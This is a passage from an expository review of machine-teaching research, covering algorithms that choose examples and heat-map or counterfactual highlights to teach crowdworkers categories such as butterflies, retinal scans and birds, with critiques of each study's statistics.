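This works only if the learner counts how often each rule fits the examples and chooses the one that fits most often. Someone who discards a rule at the first apparent contradiction may discard the correct one, and each further example adds to that risk. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) found that crowdworkers learned to label insects and birds more accurately from examples chosen for an error-prone learner than from those chosen for an error-free one.

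Telle and colleagues also tested a small language model, GPT-5-nano, as the learner. They showed it a number and asked which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divided it. Exactly one of them divided each number, so in theory a single example was always enough to identify the rule. When they chose numbers whose divisibility the model rarely misjudged, it picked the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time. With other numbers, its error rate was often above 50% and occasionally 100%.

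Forgetting causes a different problem. In the smallest possible teaching set, every example rules out at least one wrong rule that the others don't, so the learner has to remember all of them. Someone who remembers that 638 is positive but forgets that 637 is negative is left with 638 possible thresholds. If a learner has an 80% chance of remembering each of the two examples, independently of the other, they will remember both only 64% of the time. Repeating the examples helps, but the repeats are useless according to the theory. In 2018 Zhu and colleagues listed learners with limited memory as an open problem, because most models of teaching assume unlimited memory.

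Errors and forgetting raise the number of examples a person needs, but if the person's repertoire doesn't include the correct rule, no number is enough. Suppose that positions 201 to 800 out of 1,000 are positive and the learner considers only thresholds. The best available rule, "everything from 201 onwards", is wrong about the last 200 positions. The learner's accuracy will rise to 80% and stay there, however many more examples they see. On a short test, 80% accuracy could easily look like successful learning.

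A learner who has settled on an inferior rule needs a new one to consider, which labels alone may not provide. Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets*, point out that such a learner may not abandon the old rule without an explanation they can understand. They model learning as two steps, deciding which features to look at and then deciding what those features mean, and they let the teacher give the answer to the first step along with the label. They proved that the best teaching with labels alone can be worse than the best teaching with explanations by an arbitrarily large factor. Dasgupta and colleagues' example suggests why, since two examples are again enough if the teacher can tell the learner which of the 1,000 measurements to use.

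## How does an algorithm choose examples for a human learner?

An algorithm that chooses examples for people has to assume something about how they learn. Researchers have variously assumed that people jump from one simple rule to another, that they forget, that they learn as well as a good program would, or that they compare each new item with the ones they remember. These assumptions lead to different choices of examples, and sometimes to opposite advice about whether to show easy or hard ones. Nearly all the experiments taught either true labels or categories that the researchers had invented, and most compared the algorithm's choices with randomly selected images.

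### A learner who jumps between rules

Singla and colleagues designed the STRICT algorithm (2014) for a learner who keeps a rule until an answer contradicts it, then picks a new one at random. She also picks her first rule at random, and her chance of picking any rule is proportional to its weight. Mac Aodha and colleagues later assumed much the same learner in their butterfly lessons.

Every mistake that a rule makes on the images shown so far multiplies its weight by

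1 / (1 + e^(αs))

Here, s measures how far the image lies on the wrong side of the rule's boundary. A rule that misclassifies the image keeps almost half its weight when s is small and almost none when s is large. If the rule classifies the image correctly, its weight does not change.

The parameter α sets how sharply the learner reduces a rule's weight after a mistake. If s is 2, a mistake leaves the rule with 12% of its weight when α is 1 and 2% when α is 2. If α is infinite, one mistake eliminates the rule, as it does for the perfectly logical learner that Goldman and Kearns assumed. If α is close to zero, every mistake roughly halves the weight, however bad the mistake was.

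STRICT treats each rule's share of the total weight as the chance that the learner currently holds that rule. The learner's expected error is the average of the rules' error rates, weighted by those shares. Since this calculation doesn't use anyone's actual answers, a researcher can work out the whole lesson in advance and give every learner the same one.

### One step of STRICT

Suppose the hypothesis space contains three rules with equal weights: a perfect rule, a rough rule that is wrong about 20% of the images, and a useless rule that is wrong about half of them. The expected error is (0 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.233. Only the rough rule misclassifies image A, with a score of 2 on the wrong side. Only the useless rule misclassifies image B, with a score of 0.5. If α is 1, showing one of these images changes the weights as follows:

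| | Error rate | Weight at the start | Weight after A | Weight after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rough rule | 0.2 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Useless rule | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| **Expected error** | | **0.233** | **0.247** | **0.164** |

Image A almost eliminates the rough rule but raises the expected error, because a learner who gives up that rule is as likely to switch to the useless rule as to the perfect one. Image B only weakens the useless rule, but this lowers the expected error, so STRICT shows B.

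STRICT builds the set of images greedily, one at a time, because finding the smallest set that brings the expected error below a target is as hard as set cover. It scores each candidate image by adding up the weight each rule would lose, multiplied by that rule's error rate, without rescaling the remaining weights. B scores 0.104 and A scores 0.059.

The shortcut never treats an image as harmful, which is why A gets a positive value even though it would raise the expected error. It can also pick the worse of two images. After B, it gives A a higher value (0.059) than a second image like B (0.039), but A would lower the expected error to 0.142, while the second image like B would lower it to 0.127.

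The shortcut also guarantees a limit on how many images the whole lesson needs. An image removes less weight the later it comes in the lesson, and when a measure has this property of diminishing returns, called submodularity, always taking the best next item gives a nearly optimal set. Let p be the correct rule's share of the weight at the start, and ε the target for the expected error. STRICT then needs at most log(1/(pε)) times as many images as the best possible teacher would need to reach the lower target of pε/2. With the three rules above and a target of 10%, STRICT needs at most 3.4 times as many images as the best teacher would need to reach 1.7%. This guarantee is for the imaginary learner, so it applies to real people only to the extent that they resemble her.

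### STRICT with crowdworkers

Singla and colleagues tested STRICT on Mechanical Turk with three tasks, each with two categories. In one task, people learned to tell apart two invented kinds of insect, drawn by computer. In the other two, they learned to tell apart real animals: butterflies from moths, and an endangered woodpecker species from two common ones.

Each task needed a hypothesis space. For the invented insects, the researchers already knew the two relevant features, the relative size of the head and its colour contrast with the body. For butterflies and moths, they asked 60 workers to label 160 photographs. A program used the answers to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map and draw a line across it for each worker, showing where that worker seemed to separate butterflies from moths. The hypothesis space consisted of fifteen of these lines and the line that best separated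 the true categories. For woodpeckers, it consisted of 339 rules about 13 visible features, such as a red crown. Only the teaching images needed such descriptions, so people could then label photographs that nobody had described.

The researchers compared STRICT with no teaching, with random images, and with images chosen for an error-free learner (infinite α). The table gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were really equally good:

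| Task | Workers | Test images | Against no teaching | Against random images | Against error-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented insects | 780 | 10 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Butterflies and moths | 300 | 10 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Woodpeckers | 520 | 16 | below 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Teaching clearly helped, and longer lessons from STRICT helped more. The evidence that STRICT beats random images is weaker than one might expect from a study of 1,600 workers, because Singla and colleagues compared the average scores of whole groups, matched by lesson length. The insect task had 13 groups of 60 workers, probably one untaught group and one group for each of four lesson lengths under each of the three methods. If so, the comparison with random images rests on four pairs of averages. For butterflies and moths, they report that STRICT did better than random images but give no significance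 test.

STRICT's lessons began with easy images and moved to harder ones, although nobody had programmed that order. An easy image lies far from the correct boundary, where a wrong rule is often badly wrong and so loses most of its weight. The error-free method began with hard images, because a learner who never misjudges an image learns most from those near the boundary.

A teacher cannot know a real person's α. In simulations with learners whose α was 1, 2 or 3, STRICT taught about equally well when it assumed any α from 1 to 5. Assuming that learners make some mistakes seems to matter more than knowing how many.

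### Adapting to each person's answers

STRICT gives everyone the same lesson, including people who already know some of it. *Becoming the Expert* (Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow, 2015) instead adapts the lesson to each person's answers. Its algorithm starts from a neural network's measurements of how similar the images are. When a person labels an image, rightly or wrongly, the algorithm assumes that they would probably give similar images the same label. It uses this assumption to estimate how likely they are to name each remaining image correctly.

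For each image it could show next, the algorithm assumes that the person will label it correctly, spreads that label to similar images, and adds up the errors it would still expect on the rest. It then shows the image with the smallest total. At first these tend to be typical images, which resemble many others, and later they tend to be images near the borders between categories.

Crowdworkers learned the true labels of three Chinese characters, five British butterflies, four kinds of seabed animal or four groups of leaves. A lesson had three images per category and a test had ten. Between 25 and 35 people took each combination of task and method. People taught by the adaptive algorithm scored 73% on average, compared with 67% for people who saw random images (p = 0.014).

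The adaptive algorithm scored best in three of the tasks, but with leaves it did no better than random selection. Each group of leaves was a genus containing several species that looked different, and people tended to focus on one species and mistake it for the whole genus.

Every other method that Johns and colleagues tried did worse on average than showing random images. One repeatedly showed only the most central image of each category. People did well on those images during the lesson, then scored 58% on the test. Another always showed the image that the person seemed most likely to get wrong. It picked many very unusual images that taught people little about the other images, and people scored 66% on the test.

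Another group saw images chosen by the same formula the adaptive algorithm used, but in a sequence fixed beforehand by assuming that the learner would always answer correctly. This group scored 64%, nine points below the adaptive group, which suggests that the benefit came from responding to mistakes rather than from the formula. Chance may have contributed, though, because the fixed method produced only one sequence for each task.

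### Learners who forget

The adaptive algorithm assumes that an answer, once given, stays in the learner's head. Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, assumed instead that every memory fades at a rate that depends on past practice. If t is the number of steps since a card last appeared, the chance of recalling it is

2^(−t/h), where h = 2^(a × correct recalls + b × failed recalls + c)

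The half-life h is the number of steps after which the chance of recall falls to 50%. For rare animals, the researchers set a = 3, b = 1.5 and c = 0. A single correct recall then gives a half-life of eight steps, and a second extends it to 64. Eight steps later, a learner who has recalled the name once has a 50% chance of recalling it again, one who has recalled it twice has a 92% chance, and one whose only attempt failed has a 14% chance.

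At each step, the algorithm shows the card that should most increase average recall over the whole session. The best possible schedule is again too hard to compute in general. In the simplest version of the problem, this greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible result.

Hunziker and colleagues recruited 80 people to learn German words and 320 to learn the names of animals. Each person had 15 cards to learn in 40 steps, with a quiz before and another after. The researchers compared their algorithm with three other ways of scheduling the cards. These are the gains between the quizzes, in percentage points:

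| Next card | German words | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest expected benefit | 57 | 48 |
| Most likely to have been forgotten | 49 | 41 |
| Fixed rotation | 46 | 39 |
| Random | 47 | 25 |

Random scheduling did as well as a fixed rotation with German words but much worse with animals, partly because 40 random draws from 15 cards miss about one card on average. The fixed rotation is therefore the harder baseline, and the algorithm beat it by 9 points with animals and 11 with words.

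These gains are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Hunziker and colleagues counted each pairing of a person with a word as a separate observation, so 20 people with 15 words each became 300 observations. But answers from the same person tend to be correlated, so these observations are not independent. The gain over rotation with German words (p = 0.020) might well not be significant if each person were treated as a single observation.

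The study also used only one picture of each animal, in both the lesson and the quiz, so people could succeed by remembering that picture without learning the category. Scheduling could matter for a machine concept that takes many sessions to learn, but a study would have to test this with new images.

### MaxGrad and the optimal learner

In *Scaling up Recognition in Expert Domains with Crowd-source Annotations*, Wang (2022) argues that such learner models underestimate people. The MaxGrad algorithm, which Wang, Nagrecha and Vasconcelos first published in 2021, assumes an optimal learner who always adopts the rule that best fits everything seen so far.

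A neural network that has learned to recognise everyday objects, but not the categories in the lesson, stands in for the person. The algorithm trains the network on the images chosen so far, adds the remaining image that the network gets most badly wrong, and repeats. With two categories, each image's score is e^(−2m), where m is positive if the network is right, negative if it is wrong, and larger in size the more confident it is. Images with m at 2, 0.5 and −1 score 0.02, 0.37 and 7.4, so the algorithm adds the third, which the network misclassified. Wang proves that this choice brings the learner's next correction as close as possible to the one that would most rapidly reduce errors on the entire collection.

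An optimal learner given enough examples always reaches the best rule, so the teacher can affect only how fast. The assumption therefore cannot help to decide whether people can learn a concept, because it excludes failure from the start. It can still produce good lessons. Wang taught the true labels of the same butterflies and Chinese characters as Mac Aodha and colleagues, with lessons and tests of the same length. These are the average scores:

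| How the images were chosen | Butterflies | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 2018 experiment | 65.2% | 47.1% |
| STRICT, 2018 experiment | 65.0% | 51.5% |
| Random, Wang's experiment | 63.2% | 51.5% |
| Black-box teacher, Wang's experiment | 76.1% | 64.4% |
| MaxGrad, Wang's experiment | 80.3% | 81.9% |

In the 2018 experiment by Mac Aodha and colleagues, random selection did as well as STRICT on butterflies. MaxGrad beat random selection by 17 points on butterflies and 30 on characters, the largest gains reported for any of these methods. If 40 people learned from each method, those gains are about four and seven standard errors. On butterflies, MaxGrad beat the black-box teacher, which is based on the work of Liu and colleagues, by only about one standard error.

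People also scored higher than the network that had stood in for them, which Wang takes as confirmation that the optimal learner is realistic. But people could get more out of 20 images than that network did without making the best possible use of them, and they bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task.

This result is puzzling because, in their 2015 experiments, Johns and colleagues also tried showing the image that the learner seemed most likely to get wrong, and it did no better than random selection. MaxGrad uses nearly the same principle but simulates the learner differently. Johns and colleagues estimated what people knew by extending their answers to similar images, whereas MaxGrad retrains a network that is already fairly good at recognizing images. The same image can therefore be very hard for one simulated learner and ordinary for the other. The images and participants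 also differed, and no experiment has tested these explanations separately.

MaxGrad and STRICT make different assumptions, but both concentrate on correcting large errors before turning to fine distinctions. The image that MaxGrad ranks as hardest is one the simulated learner gets confidently wrong, rather than a borderline case. STRICT gives the most credit to images that bad rules place far on the wrong side of the boundary.

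### Learners who compare with remembered examples

In another psychological account, the exemplar model, people store the examples they have seen instead of forming rules, and judge a new item by its similarity to the stored examples of each category. *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) used such a model to design lessons about two categories of line length that the researchers had invented, roughly "short" and "long".

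If S is an item's total similarity to the "long" examples and T its total similarity to the "short" ones, each including a constant for background noise, the model gives the probability of answering "long" as

S^γ / (S^γ + T^γ)

The exponent γ represents how much of their memory people can use when they decide. If S is 1.2 times T and γ is 4.8, the value Patil and colleagues fitted to earlier data from people, the probability of answering "long" is 71%. With γ ten times higher, it is more than 99.9%. When the difference in similarity is small, a learner with limited access to memory therefore makes many more mistakes than one with good access.

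The algorithm searched for the 20 training lines that would give each kind of learner the fewest errors on a test. For the limited learner, it put all the short lines in one tight clump and all the long lines in another, both far from the boundary. For the high-capacity learner, almost nothing mattered except that the two lines closest to the boundary were equally far from it, so clumps near the boundary, clumps far from it and evenly spread lines were equally good.

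Patil and colleagues then taught 600 crowdworkers, each with one of four kinds of examples: lines clumped far from the boundary, lines clumped near it, spread lines or random lines. They tested everyone on 60 lines. People who saw the far clumps or the spread lines did best. Those who saw the near clumps did worse than those who saw random lines, as the model of the limited learner had predicted. The predicted scores were about 76% for far clumps, 74% for spread lines, 67% for random lines and 60% for near clumps. The best possible score was 78%, because the categories overlapped.

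According to the theory of the teaching dimension, a teacher should show lines on either side of the boundary. These examples failed here, even though 97% of the participants could tell which of the two nearest training lines was longer when they saw them side by side. Participants probably had trouble remembering a length from one trial to the next.

The comparison with random selection is harder to interpret than the comparison between clumps. In the random lessons, the researchers drew the labels from the overlapping categories, so a line just longer than the boundary could be labelled "short". The designed lessons always labelled lines according to the boundary. Some of the advantage over random selection may therefore have come from clearer feedback rather than better lines.

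### From lines to rocks

Natural categories, such as types of rock, vary in more ways than length. Nosofsky (2018) proposed using psychological models to simulate different ways of teaching, as Patil and colleagues had done, and then testing only the promising ones on people. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning* (2018), Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel taught novices to sort photographs of rocks into geologists' categories and varied which examples the novices studied. In *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars* (2019), Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues then used an exemplar model to look for the best rocks to show.

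Nosofsky and colleagues compared four kinds of lesson, all of which taught true labels. People classified new rocks significantly better after studying a broad range of examples from each category than after concentrating on a small set of examples. The model had predicted this, but some of its other predictions were wrong. The researchers suspect that their measurements of the rocks understated how alike members of the same category look to people. Once they adjusted the model for this, it fit the results of all four kinds of lesson much better.

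The findings on rocks seem to contradict those on lines, where two tight clumps of examples worked well. This is probably because lines differ only in length, so one typical short line represents all the other short lines. A single piece of granite doesn't show how much granite can vary, just as leaves from one species didn't show people what the rest of the genus looked like. For categories like these, random selection is hard to beat because a random sample is usually varied.

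### Human teachers and the order of lessons

Most of these experiments only tested whether an algorithm could beat chance. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025) compared two models with human teachers. Learners studied example necklaces and tried to work out the motifs, or repeated patterns, behind them. One model chose necklaces based on what a learner would infer from them, and the other, simpler model sampled from the necklaces that fit the motifs.

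Learners identified more motifs with examples from the teaching model than with those from the simpler model, but they did best with examples from human teachers. In the statistical analysis, the human teachers' advantage over the simpler model was about twice the teaching model's (0.70 against 0.35). The human teachers already knew the invented patterns they were teaching, whereas someone would have to learn a machine concept before people could teach it this way.

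According to *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026), researchers know little about how human teachers balance typical examples against varied ones. The paper compares people's choices with dataset distillation, a family of methods for compressing a large training set into a few examples, and suggests that these methods could model human teaching.

The effect of the order of examples is also unclear. A lesson from STRICT differs from a random one in both its images and their order, so either or both could explain a better score. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the order but kept the mixture of examples the same. Its 207 participants learned to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad ones. The researchers had set the sorting rule and its exceptions. In one condition, exceptions rose from none in the first block of 48 trials to half in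 the fifth. In another, they made up a quarter of every block. Both groups saw 60 exceptions in 240 trials, so any difference between them in the final test, which gave no feedback, would have to come from the order.

### Choosing examples of a model's outputs

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021) describes an algorithm that chooses examples to show people how a neural network classifies images. Some participants saw a target image with four examples chosen by the algorithm, two from each of two categories. Others saw random examples or none. The algorithm rated each set of four examples by the probability that a simulated learner who saw the set would classify the target as the network did.

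The researchers also showed some participants category names such as "flagpole" and "barn", and showed others only "Category A" and "Category B". Without familiar names, people have to infer each category's meaning from the examples, as they would with a machine concept that has no name. However, the examples stayed on the screen with the target, so the experiment tests how well the examples explain one decision, not what people remember from a lesson.

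A longer lesson on a model's outputs would have to treat mistakes differently than most of the lessons above did. Singla and colleagues, like Mac Aodha and colleagues, removed any teaching image that their target rule misclassified. That makes sense when the lesson teaches true labels, because the true label of such an image contradicts the rule being taught. But if the lesson is meant to teach what the model does, both the lesson and the test should include the model's mistakes.

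## Does marking the relevant part of an image help people learn?

Most of the lessons described so far gave people only the correct answer after each image. Someone who calls a Viceroy a Monarch learns that she was wrong, but has to work out for herself which part of the butterfly she misread. Researchers have tried marking that part with heat maps, circles, arrows and moving dots. Nearly all of these experiments taught true labels, and in most of them a trained network determined what to mark.

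### How a heat map is made

The heat maps in the butterfly lessons by Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) came from the end of the network. One of its last layers lays a coarse grid over the photograph and records how strongly each of 64 visual patterns appears in each square. The final layer turns these measurements into a score for each species. It gives every pattern a weight, which is positive if the pattern counts towards the species and negative if it counts against it. The heat map applies the same weights to each square separately:

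heat at a square = sum over patterns of (weight for the species × strength at that square) + a constant

Suppose a network has only two patterns, a black band with a weight of 3 for "Viceroy" and white spots with a weight of −1. If the constant is zero, three squares of a photograph might come out like this:

| Square | Band strength | Spot strength | Heat | Rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
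| On a black band | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| On white spots | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |

The white spots end up colder than the background because they count against "Viceroy".

Mac Aodha and colleagues always computed the map from the weights for the true label. If the network mistakes a Viceroy for a Monarch, the map still marks the network's evidence for "Viceroy", so the learner never sees the reason for the mistake. The paper's example maps mark the black band on the Viceroy and the white spots on the Queen's wings, both of which naturalists already use to identify these species.

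### How EXPLAIN chooses images

Mac Aodha and colleagues call their full method EXPLAIN. It extends STRICT, which picks the image that would leave its imaginary learner with the least expected error. EXPLAIN multiplies that remaining error by two more factors and picks the image with the smallest product:

remaining error × 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difficulty)) × 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × distance))

The difficulty is the entropy of the heat map, the average of −h log h over all its pixels, where h is the heat at a pixel. It is zero if every pixel is fully hot or fully cold, and it grows as more pixels fall in between. The algorithm therefore favours images whose maps mark a small, sharply bounded area. The researchers also adjust for the average difficulty of each category, so no category gains from having clearer maps overall. The distance is how much the image differs from others in its category, according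 to the network's measurements. Mac Aodha and colleagues added it because STRICT tended to pick outliers.

The first factor probably had only a small effect. The value of −h log h never exceeds 0.37, and the researchers set β to 1, so the factor is at most 18% larger for the blurriest possible map than for a perfectly sharp one in the same category.

Neither factor represents what a person learns from a heat map. Both are the same for every rule in the hypothesis space, so they don't change which rules the imaginary learner considers likely. EXPLAIN favors typical-looking images with clear maps, and relies on people learning from the maps.

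### Heat maps or better images?

The largest gains came from retinal scans. Learners had to sort cross-sections of the retina into normal ones, ones with macular oedema (a swelling) and ones with subretinal fluid. Retina specialists had supplied the true labels. The lessons and tests were as long as those with butterflies. The heat map appeared only after the learner had answered, flashing on and off over the image every half-second, and it never appeared in the test. These were the average test scores:

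| Teaching images | Heat maps | Retinal scans | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 51.05% | 65.20% |
| Random | Yes | 62.58% | 67.31% |
| Chosen by STRICT | No | 64.63% | 65.00% |
| Chosen by EXPLAIN | Yes | 72.38% | 68.33% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the heat maps, because both groups saw randomly chosen images. The maps added 11.5 points with retinal scans, 11.9 with handwritten Chinese characters and 2.1 with butterflies, although EXPLAIN's own choice of characters worked poorly. If the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 3.3 points, as estimated earlier, the maps clearly helped with scans and characters, but the gain with butterflies could easily be due to chance.

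Everyone in the second and fourth rows saw heat maps, so comparing those rows shows the effect of image selection. Selecting images with EXPLAIN added another 9.8 points with scans and 1.0 with butterflies. The maps and the choice of images therefore each account for roughly half of the 21-point gain with scans.

EXPLAIN led STRICT by nearly eight points, but it used heat maps and also chose more typical images. It is harder to tell how much each contributed, because nobody saw EXPLAIN's images without the maps.

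Mac Aodha and colleagues suggest that marking the relevant part helped so much with the scans partly because these were probably the images least familiar to the learners. The scans are also all aligned the same way and have no confusing background, so the network could produce maps that located the signs of disease precisely. Butterflies appear at any angle and against any background, and many learners still confused the three similar species at the end.

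What a map marks evidently matters more than having a map at all. In the 2021 leaf experiment by Colin and colleagues, where people were learning a model's outputs, maps unrelated to the model helped much less than the most useful maps. A flashing overlay might also help just by making people look longer.

### Highlights that contrast two categories

A heat map for "Viceroy" is the same whether the learner answered "Monarch" or "Cabbage White", but those two mistakes need different corrections. A counterfactual can address each mistake by marking what distinguishes the true category from the one the learner chose.

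Goyal and colleagues published a method for this in 2019. It takes a photograph from each of the two categories and looks for a part of the second that, when copied into the first, would push the network towards the second category. If each photograph is divided into a 7 × 7 grid, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps. The best single swap gives a pair of regions to highlight, one in each photograph. With photographs of 200 bird species, the network changed its answer after 5.5 swaps on average.

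*SCOUT* (2020) describes a test of the highlights by Goyal and colleagues, in which people learned to sort birds of two species. After each mistake, learners saw highlights contrasting the true species with the one they had picked. They then sorted more birds without visual aids, and did better than people who had only been told whether their answers were right. This supports highlighting, but the test used only one pair of species, so the result might depend on how those two differ.

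*SCOUT* introduced another way to find such regions, and its lessons showed only the highlighted regions clearly, to keep learners from picking up cues elsewhere in the image. Goyal and colleagues had drawn boxes on the photographs, so learners could still pick up cues outside the boxes.

*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) extended the test to 155 pairs of bird species, chosen because a network often confused them. It tried to fix a weakness of the earlier methods, which often matched different body parts, so a learner might see one bird's beak highlighted next to the other bird's wing. Goyal and colleagues' method picked the same part of both birds in only 17% of its first swaps. The new method penalizes swaps between regions that look like different parts, which raised the figure to 40%.

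In the experiment, 25 crowdworkers studied ten pairs of photographs for each pair of species, with everything outside the highlighted regions blurred. The researchers replaced the species' names with "class A" and "class B", because a name like "Red Headed Woodpecker" gives the answer away. Participants then sorted ten unblurred photographs. They had already seen these once, before the lesson, but without any labels. These were their scores, where guessing would give 50%:

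| Source of the highlights | Random photographs | Photographs favouring the new method |
|---|---|---|
| *SCOUT* | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| *Making Heads or Tails* | 80.5% | 82.1% |

For the second column, the researchers picked photographs on which the new method matched body parts better than the older ones. The older methods' low scores there show what goes wrong when highlights don't match, but they don't show how those methods usually perform. A learner who sees two beaks can notice that one is longer, but comparing a beak with a wing teaches her little about how the species differ, even if both matter to the network.

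In the experiment, people learned enough from a few small regions of ten pairs of photographs to sort whole birds with about 80% accuracy. No group studied whole photographs, so the experiment can't show that highlighting works better than not highlighting.

### Do highlights add anything to well-chosen images?

MaxGrad, an algorithm that shows the image its simulated learner gets most wrong, produced high scores without highlights. In *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2021) added counterfactual highlights to it and called the result CMaxGrad. If a learner calls a Viceroy a Monarch, she sees the Viceroy beside a real Monarch, with a region circled on each. This pair shows her that if the first butterfly were a Monarch, its circled region would look like the one on the second. CMaxGrad also picks images differently, giving equal weight to the simulated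 learner's error on the whole image and its error on the highlighted region alone.

People taught the true labels with CMaxGrad scored 84.1% on butterflies and 84.6% on Chinese characters, compared with 80.3% and 81.9% for people taught with MaxGrad. Wang and Vasconcelos call the improvement significant, but individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations mostly near 20 points. If each group had 40 people, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about four points, which is larger than either gain. A gain of 3.8 points would reach two standard errors only with roughly 200 people per group. CMaxGrad also chose different images, so even a reliable gain might not come from the circles marking the relevant part of each image.

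Heat maps raised scores by two points when the butterfly images were random, and circles raised them by four when the images were well chosen. MaxGrad's images, without any marking, led to scores 15 points higher than random images had in the 2018 experiment. So for butterflies, the choice of images seems to matter much more than the marking.

Wang and Vasconcelos wanted better-taught crowdworkers for a practical purpose. In their framework, called MEMORABLE, experts label a small part of a collection, an algorithm uses those images to teach crowdworkers, and the crowdworkers label the rest. A new classifier then learns from all the labels. Each worker studied 20 images and labelled 30, and the majority of three workers decided each label. The table shows how accurate the resulting classifiers were:

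| Labels used for training | Butterflies | Gulls |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels only | 59.4% | 58.3% |
| Plus workers taught by MaxGrad | 74.7% | 56.3% |
| Plus workers taught by CMaxGrad | 77.5% | 60.2% |

The workers' labels improved the classifier a great deal for butterflies, whether or not the workers had been taught with highlights. For five species of gull, the labels made the classifier slightly better if the workers had been taught with highlights and slightly worse if they hadn't. But the test contained only 149 gulls, so the gap between the two methods is about six birds.

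Crowdworkers' labels can be useful for training classifiers even when some are wrong, because most of the mistakes are between species that look alike. In simulations, classifiers trained on labels with such mistakes were 5 to 10% more accurate than those trained on labels with evenly spread mistakes. For butterflies, perfect labels were only marginally better than labels with the mistakes made by people taught with MaxGrad.

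Zhou, Nelakurthi and colleagues (2020), in *Crowd Teaching with Imperfect Labels*, tested a teaching algorithm with and without explanations. Sixty-one graduate students learned to tell wild from domestic cats, wild from domestic members of the dog family, or documents about encryption from documents about operating systems. The explanations were heat maps on the images and highlighted words in the documents. Labelling accuracy rose significantly more among students who saw explanations.

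The students in that experiment learned from the network's predictions, shown with their probabilities, rather than from the true labels. The researchers had also corrupted 15% of the image labels and 25% of the document labels used to train the network, so some of the predictions the students saw were probably wrong. Explanations apparently helped even though the predictions were unreliable. However, only about seven students took each combination of the three tasks and three versions of the algorithm, too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

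### When the highlights stay on

Heat maps and circles would be of little use for learning if people always needed them. The test images in the experiments by Mac Aodha and colleagues and in *Making Heads or Tails* had no highlights, so people had learned something they could apply unaided. Neither study tested people again after a delay.

A study using bird photographs shows how easily help can be mistaken for learning. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me*, Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021) wanted to mark only what experts notice and novices miss. They estimated experts' attention from a network trained on expert labels, rather than from experts' eye movements. For novices, they used crowdworkers' descriptions of the same photographs ("a yellow, long, pointy beak") and a program that matched the words to regions. They then removed the novices' regions from the network's and,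 of those left, kept the ones that best made up the lost accuracy.

Fifty people with different levels of skill tried to pick, out of five photographs, the one showing the same species as a target bird. They later repeated the trials they had failed, with regions of the target highlighted. The share they now got right depended on what the highlights marked:

| Highlighted regions | Failed trials corrected |
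|---|---|
| What novices notice | 40.0% |
| What the network uses | 47.1% |
| What the network uses and novices miss | 53.4% |

Some people would have corrected their wrong answers without help, just by guessing again. Chang and colleagues don't report how often people succeeded on a second try without highlights, so the 40% is the best available baseline. Marking what novices miss improved on that baseline by about 13 points.

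The highlights stayed on throughout these second attempts, so the 53% measures how well people recognise birds with assistance. Chang and colleagues describe their aim as turning ordinary people into better experts, but they did not test whether participants would later find the highlighted regions in an unmarked photograph.

The study is still useful for designing highlights. Highlights help more when they mark what people would have overlooked, and when there are only a few of them. People did best with three marked regions. They did much worse with seven, and complained that they couldn't make sense of the clutter.

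### Where to look and what to see

Highlights can teach people where to look without teaching them how to interpret what they find. In *Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise*, Roads, Mozer and Busey (2016) call the first skill attentional expertise and the second procedural expertise. They used fingerprints to try to train attentional expertise alone, without teaching people to assign labels. The highlights came from people instead of a network.

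Twelve novices looked at pairs of fingerprints while a red spot blinked where an experienced examiner had looked. When a novice's eyes reached the spot, it moved to the examiner's next point of attention. Each novice followed one examiner's gaze over eight pairs of prints, viewing each pair eight times. Before and after this training, the novices inspected those pairs and eight new ones without the spot. A statistical model scored whether their eye movements were more like an expert's or a novice's.

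After training, the novices looked at fingerprints more like experts do, and the change was about as large on the new prints as on the old ones. In a second experiment, 12 other people who followed the gaze of novices did not start looking at fingerprints more like experts. Simply spending time with fingerprints therefore doesn't explain the first result.

A third experiment tested how precise the learning was. This time the spot followed an expert's gaze from a different pair of prints, so it no longer pointed to the small ridge endings and forks that identify a particular finger. It still drew people towards the centre of the print, where the overall flow of the ridges is clearest. Their eye movements again became more like an expert's, and the gain was not significantly smaller than in the first experiment. Another analysis found less transfer to new prints, but Roads and colleagues think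 there is only weak evidence that people learned about fine detail.

It is also unknown whether the novices became better at matching fingerprints. Roads and colleagues didn't ask them to judge whether the prints matched, because 26 of the 28 pairs matched, which left too few mismatches to measure accuracy. They mention an earlier study in which people who followed moving highlights became better at finding defects in circuit boards, but its two groups may have spent different amounts of time looking at the boards.

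Looking in the right place is not always enough, even for experts. Roads and colleagues cite research on medical images in which experts' eyes lingered on abnormalities that they then failed to report.

In most of the lessons with heat maps or circles, people also received the true label, so they could learn what to look for by comparing the marked regions of differently labelled images. This works only if they can see the difference once they know where it is. Chen and colleagues (2018) found a case where people could not. The researchers taught crowdworkers the true labels of two kinds of invented alien, two kinds of invented bug and three pairs of bird species, with arrows pointing to the features that determined each label. About 30 people took each kind of lesson.

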